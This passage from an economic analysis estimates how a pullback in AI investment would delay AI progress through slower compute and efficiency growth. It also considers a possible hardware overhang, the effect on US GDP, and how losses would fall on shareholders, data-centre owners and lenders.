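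| Computing power over three years | Efficiency gains | Growth in effective compute | Shortfall against the trend | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend, 36-fold | Full speed | 7,800-fold | None | None |
| No growth | Full speed | 216-fold | 36-fold | 14 months |
| No growth | Half speed | 15-fold | 530-fold | 25 months |
| Spending down 35%, 3.8-fold | Full speed | 830-fold | 9-fold | 9 months |
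| Spending down 35%, 3.8-fold | Half speed | 56-fold | 140-fold | 20 months |

The shortfalls look enormous because the trend is steep. A 36-fold shortfall is a little over a year of progress at 20-fold a year.

The estimated delay depends heavily on the sixfold figure, which is uncertain. If efficiency had been improving 50-fold a year, a complete halt in the growth of computing power would delay progress by about eight months. If efficiency hadn't been improving at all, the delay would be the full three years. The proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues also gives a three-year delay for a complete halt, and almost two years for the case where spending falls 35%.

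The trend is too high a baseline, however, because companies would have to spend about $13 trillion a year by the third year, more than a tenth of world output, to keep computing power growing 3.3-fold a year. Suppose instead that without a pullback spending would rise by 45% next year and 10% in each of the following two, roughly as analysts expect. Computing power would then grow about eightfold in three years, only twice as much as in the pullback. Compared with this path, the pullback delays AI progress by four months if efficiency keeps improving at full speed and by about 17 months if it improves at half speed.

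Most of the delay therefore comes from slower algorithmic progress, so the main question for a forecaster is whether labs can keep their researchers and keep running experiments. A roughly comparable case is Larsen and Dean's proposal that labs use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable, starting in January 2027. The lab in their example would have to cut the computing power for this work by more than three quarters, which would slow progress to roughly half speed according to Tadepalli's formula. Larsen and Dean estimate that the limit would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

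### Hardware overhang

Progress might also jump when funding returned. Gleave told AI Impacts in 2019 that another AI winter could lead to a hardware overhang, where cheap computing power is available but AI developers aren't using it. With new funding, they could buy a lot of it at once. Otherwise, he thought a sudden influx of computing power was unlikely, because rich organisations were already spending billions of dollars on it.

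Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so chip development would probably slow in a pullback, although sales of chips for phones and ordinary computers would still pay for some of it. The argument assumes that chips keep getting better while AI companies buy fewer of them, so a slowdown would weaken it.

The next table tests the argument with both fast and slow chip development. Spending returns to its peak four years after first reaching it. The last two columns compare the computing power bought in the year of recovery with the amount bought the year before.

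| Chip performance per dollar | Bought in the recovery year, compared with the old peak | Jump in one year if spending had been 40% below the peak | Jump in one year if spending had been 90% below the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 4 times | 2.4 times | 14 times |
| Doubles every four years | 2 times | 2.0 times | 12 times |
| Doesn't improve | The same | 1.7 times | 10 times |

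If spending fell 40% and then recovered, the jump in computing power sold would be no larger than in an ordinary year of the current boom, when it has grown about 2.5-fold. Companies would have kept buying better chips during the pullback, so they would already have most of the gains from better hardware. A sudden leap would require a funding collapse like the one in machine translation, and even then most of the leap would come from the returning money.

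Better algorithms don't add much to the overhang either, because labs can use them immediately on the chips they have. An exception is any method that works only at a scale nobody could afford during the winter. Labs could try several of those at once when funding returned, which might make progress faster than the table implies. But they would first have to build large data centres and connect them to the grid, which would take a year or more.

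Computing power could become cheaper even without better chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that the boom has raised the price of memory chips and other things data centres need. In a pullback those prices would probably fall, and bankrupt neoclouds might sell their equipment cheaply. A university that can't afford a large experiment today might be able to run it then. This would help research during the pullback, so progress would jump less afterwards.

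### The wider economy

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the data-centre building boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. About 1.3 percentage points of that is above the earlier trend, but the United States imports roughly three quarters of the extra equipment and construction, and imports don't add to GDP.

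The rise in share prices has had a similar effect, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. In Furman's simulation, if both reversed, the economy would grow about half a percentage point less in the first year and a quarter of a point less in the second, with nothing resembling a recession.

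This effect is much smaller than the 2% of GDP that TS Lombard expects from a full reversal. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, and warns in *What If?* that it handles the financial system poorly and tends to show small responses. The model may therefore miss the most dangerous possibility, that failed data centre loans make banks unwilling to lend to other borrowers.

Some businesses would benefit from a pullback. The boom has pushed up interest rates, which discourages housebuilding. Private investment outside computing equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1%, and lower rates would help some of it recover. AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far, according to Carollo and colleagues, so the economy wouldn't lose much output just because companies stopped expanding their data centres. The larger loss would come from delaying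 any future gains.

### Who would bear the losses

Shareholders would lose first. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release, so an ordinary index fund is a large bet on AI.

Many investors and lenders would share the losses on the data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) finds that the capital expenditure of five large American companies will this year exceed their combined cash flow from operations for the first time. Developers, infrastructure funds, property investment trusts and private equity firms therefore own many of the sites that these companies rent. Banks and private credit funds lend to the owners, and some package the loans into securities and sell them to other investors.

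When a data centre loses value, its owners take the first loss and its lenders take the rest. If the owners put $2 billion into a $10 billion data centre and borrow the other $8 billion, a fall in its value to $6 billion wipes out their stake. The lenders can then recover only $6 billion by selling it, so they lose $2 billion.

Lenders are fairly safe as long as a company like Microsoft keeps paying rent under a long lease. They face more risk when a lease ends or when the tenant is a lab that depends on new investment. Their risk also depends on the collateral, since a building with a grid connection may be rented again after a slump, but old chips could be worth little. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that lenders are starting to finance chips in the same way as buildings.
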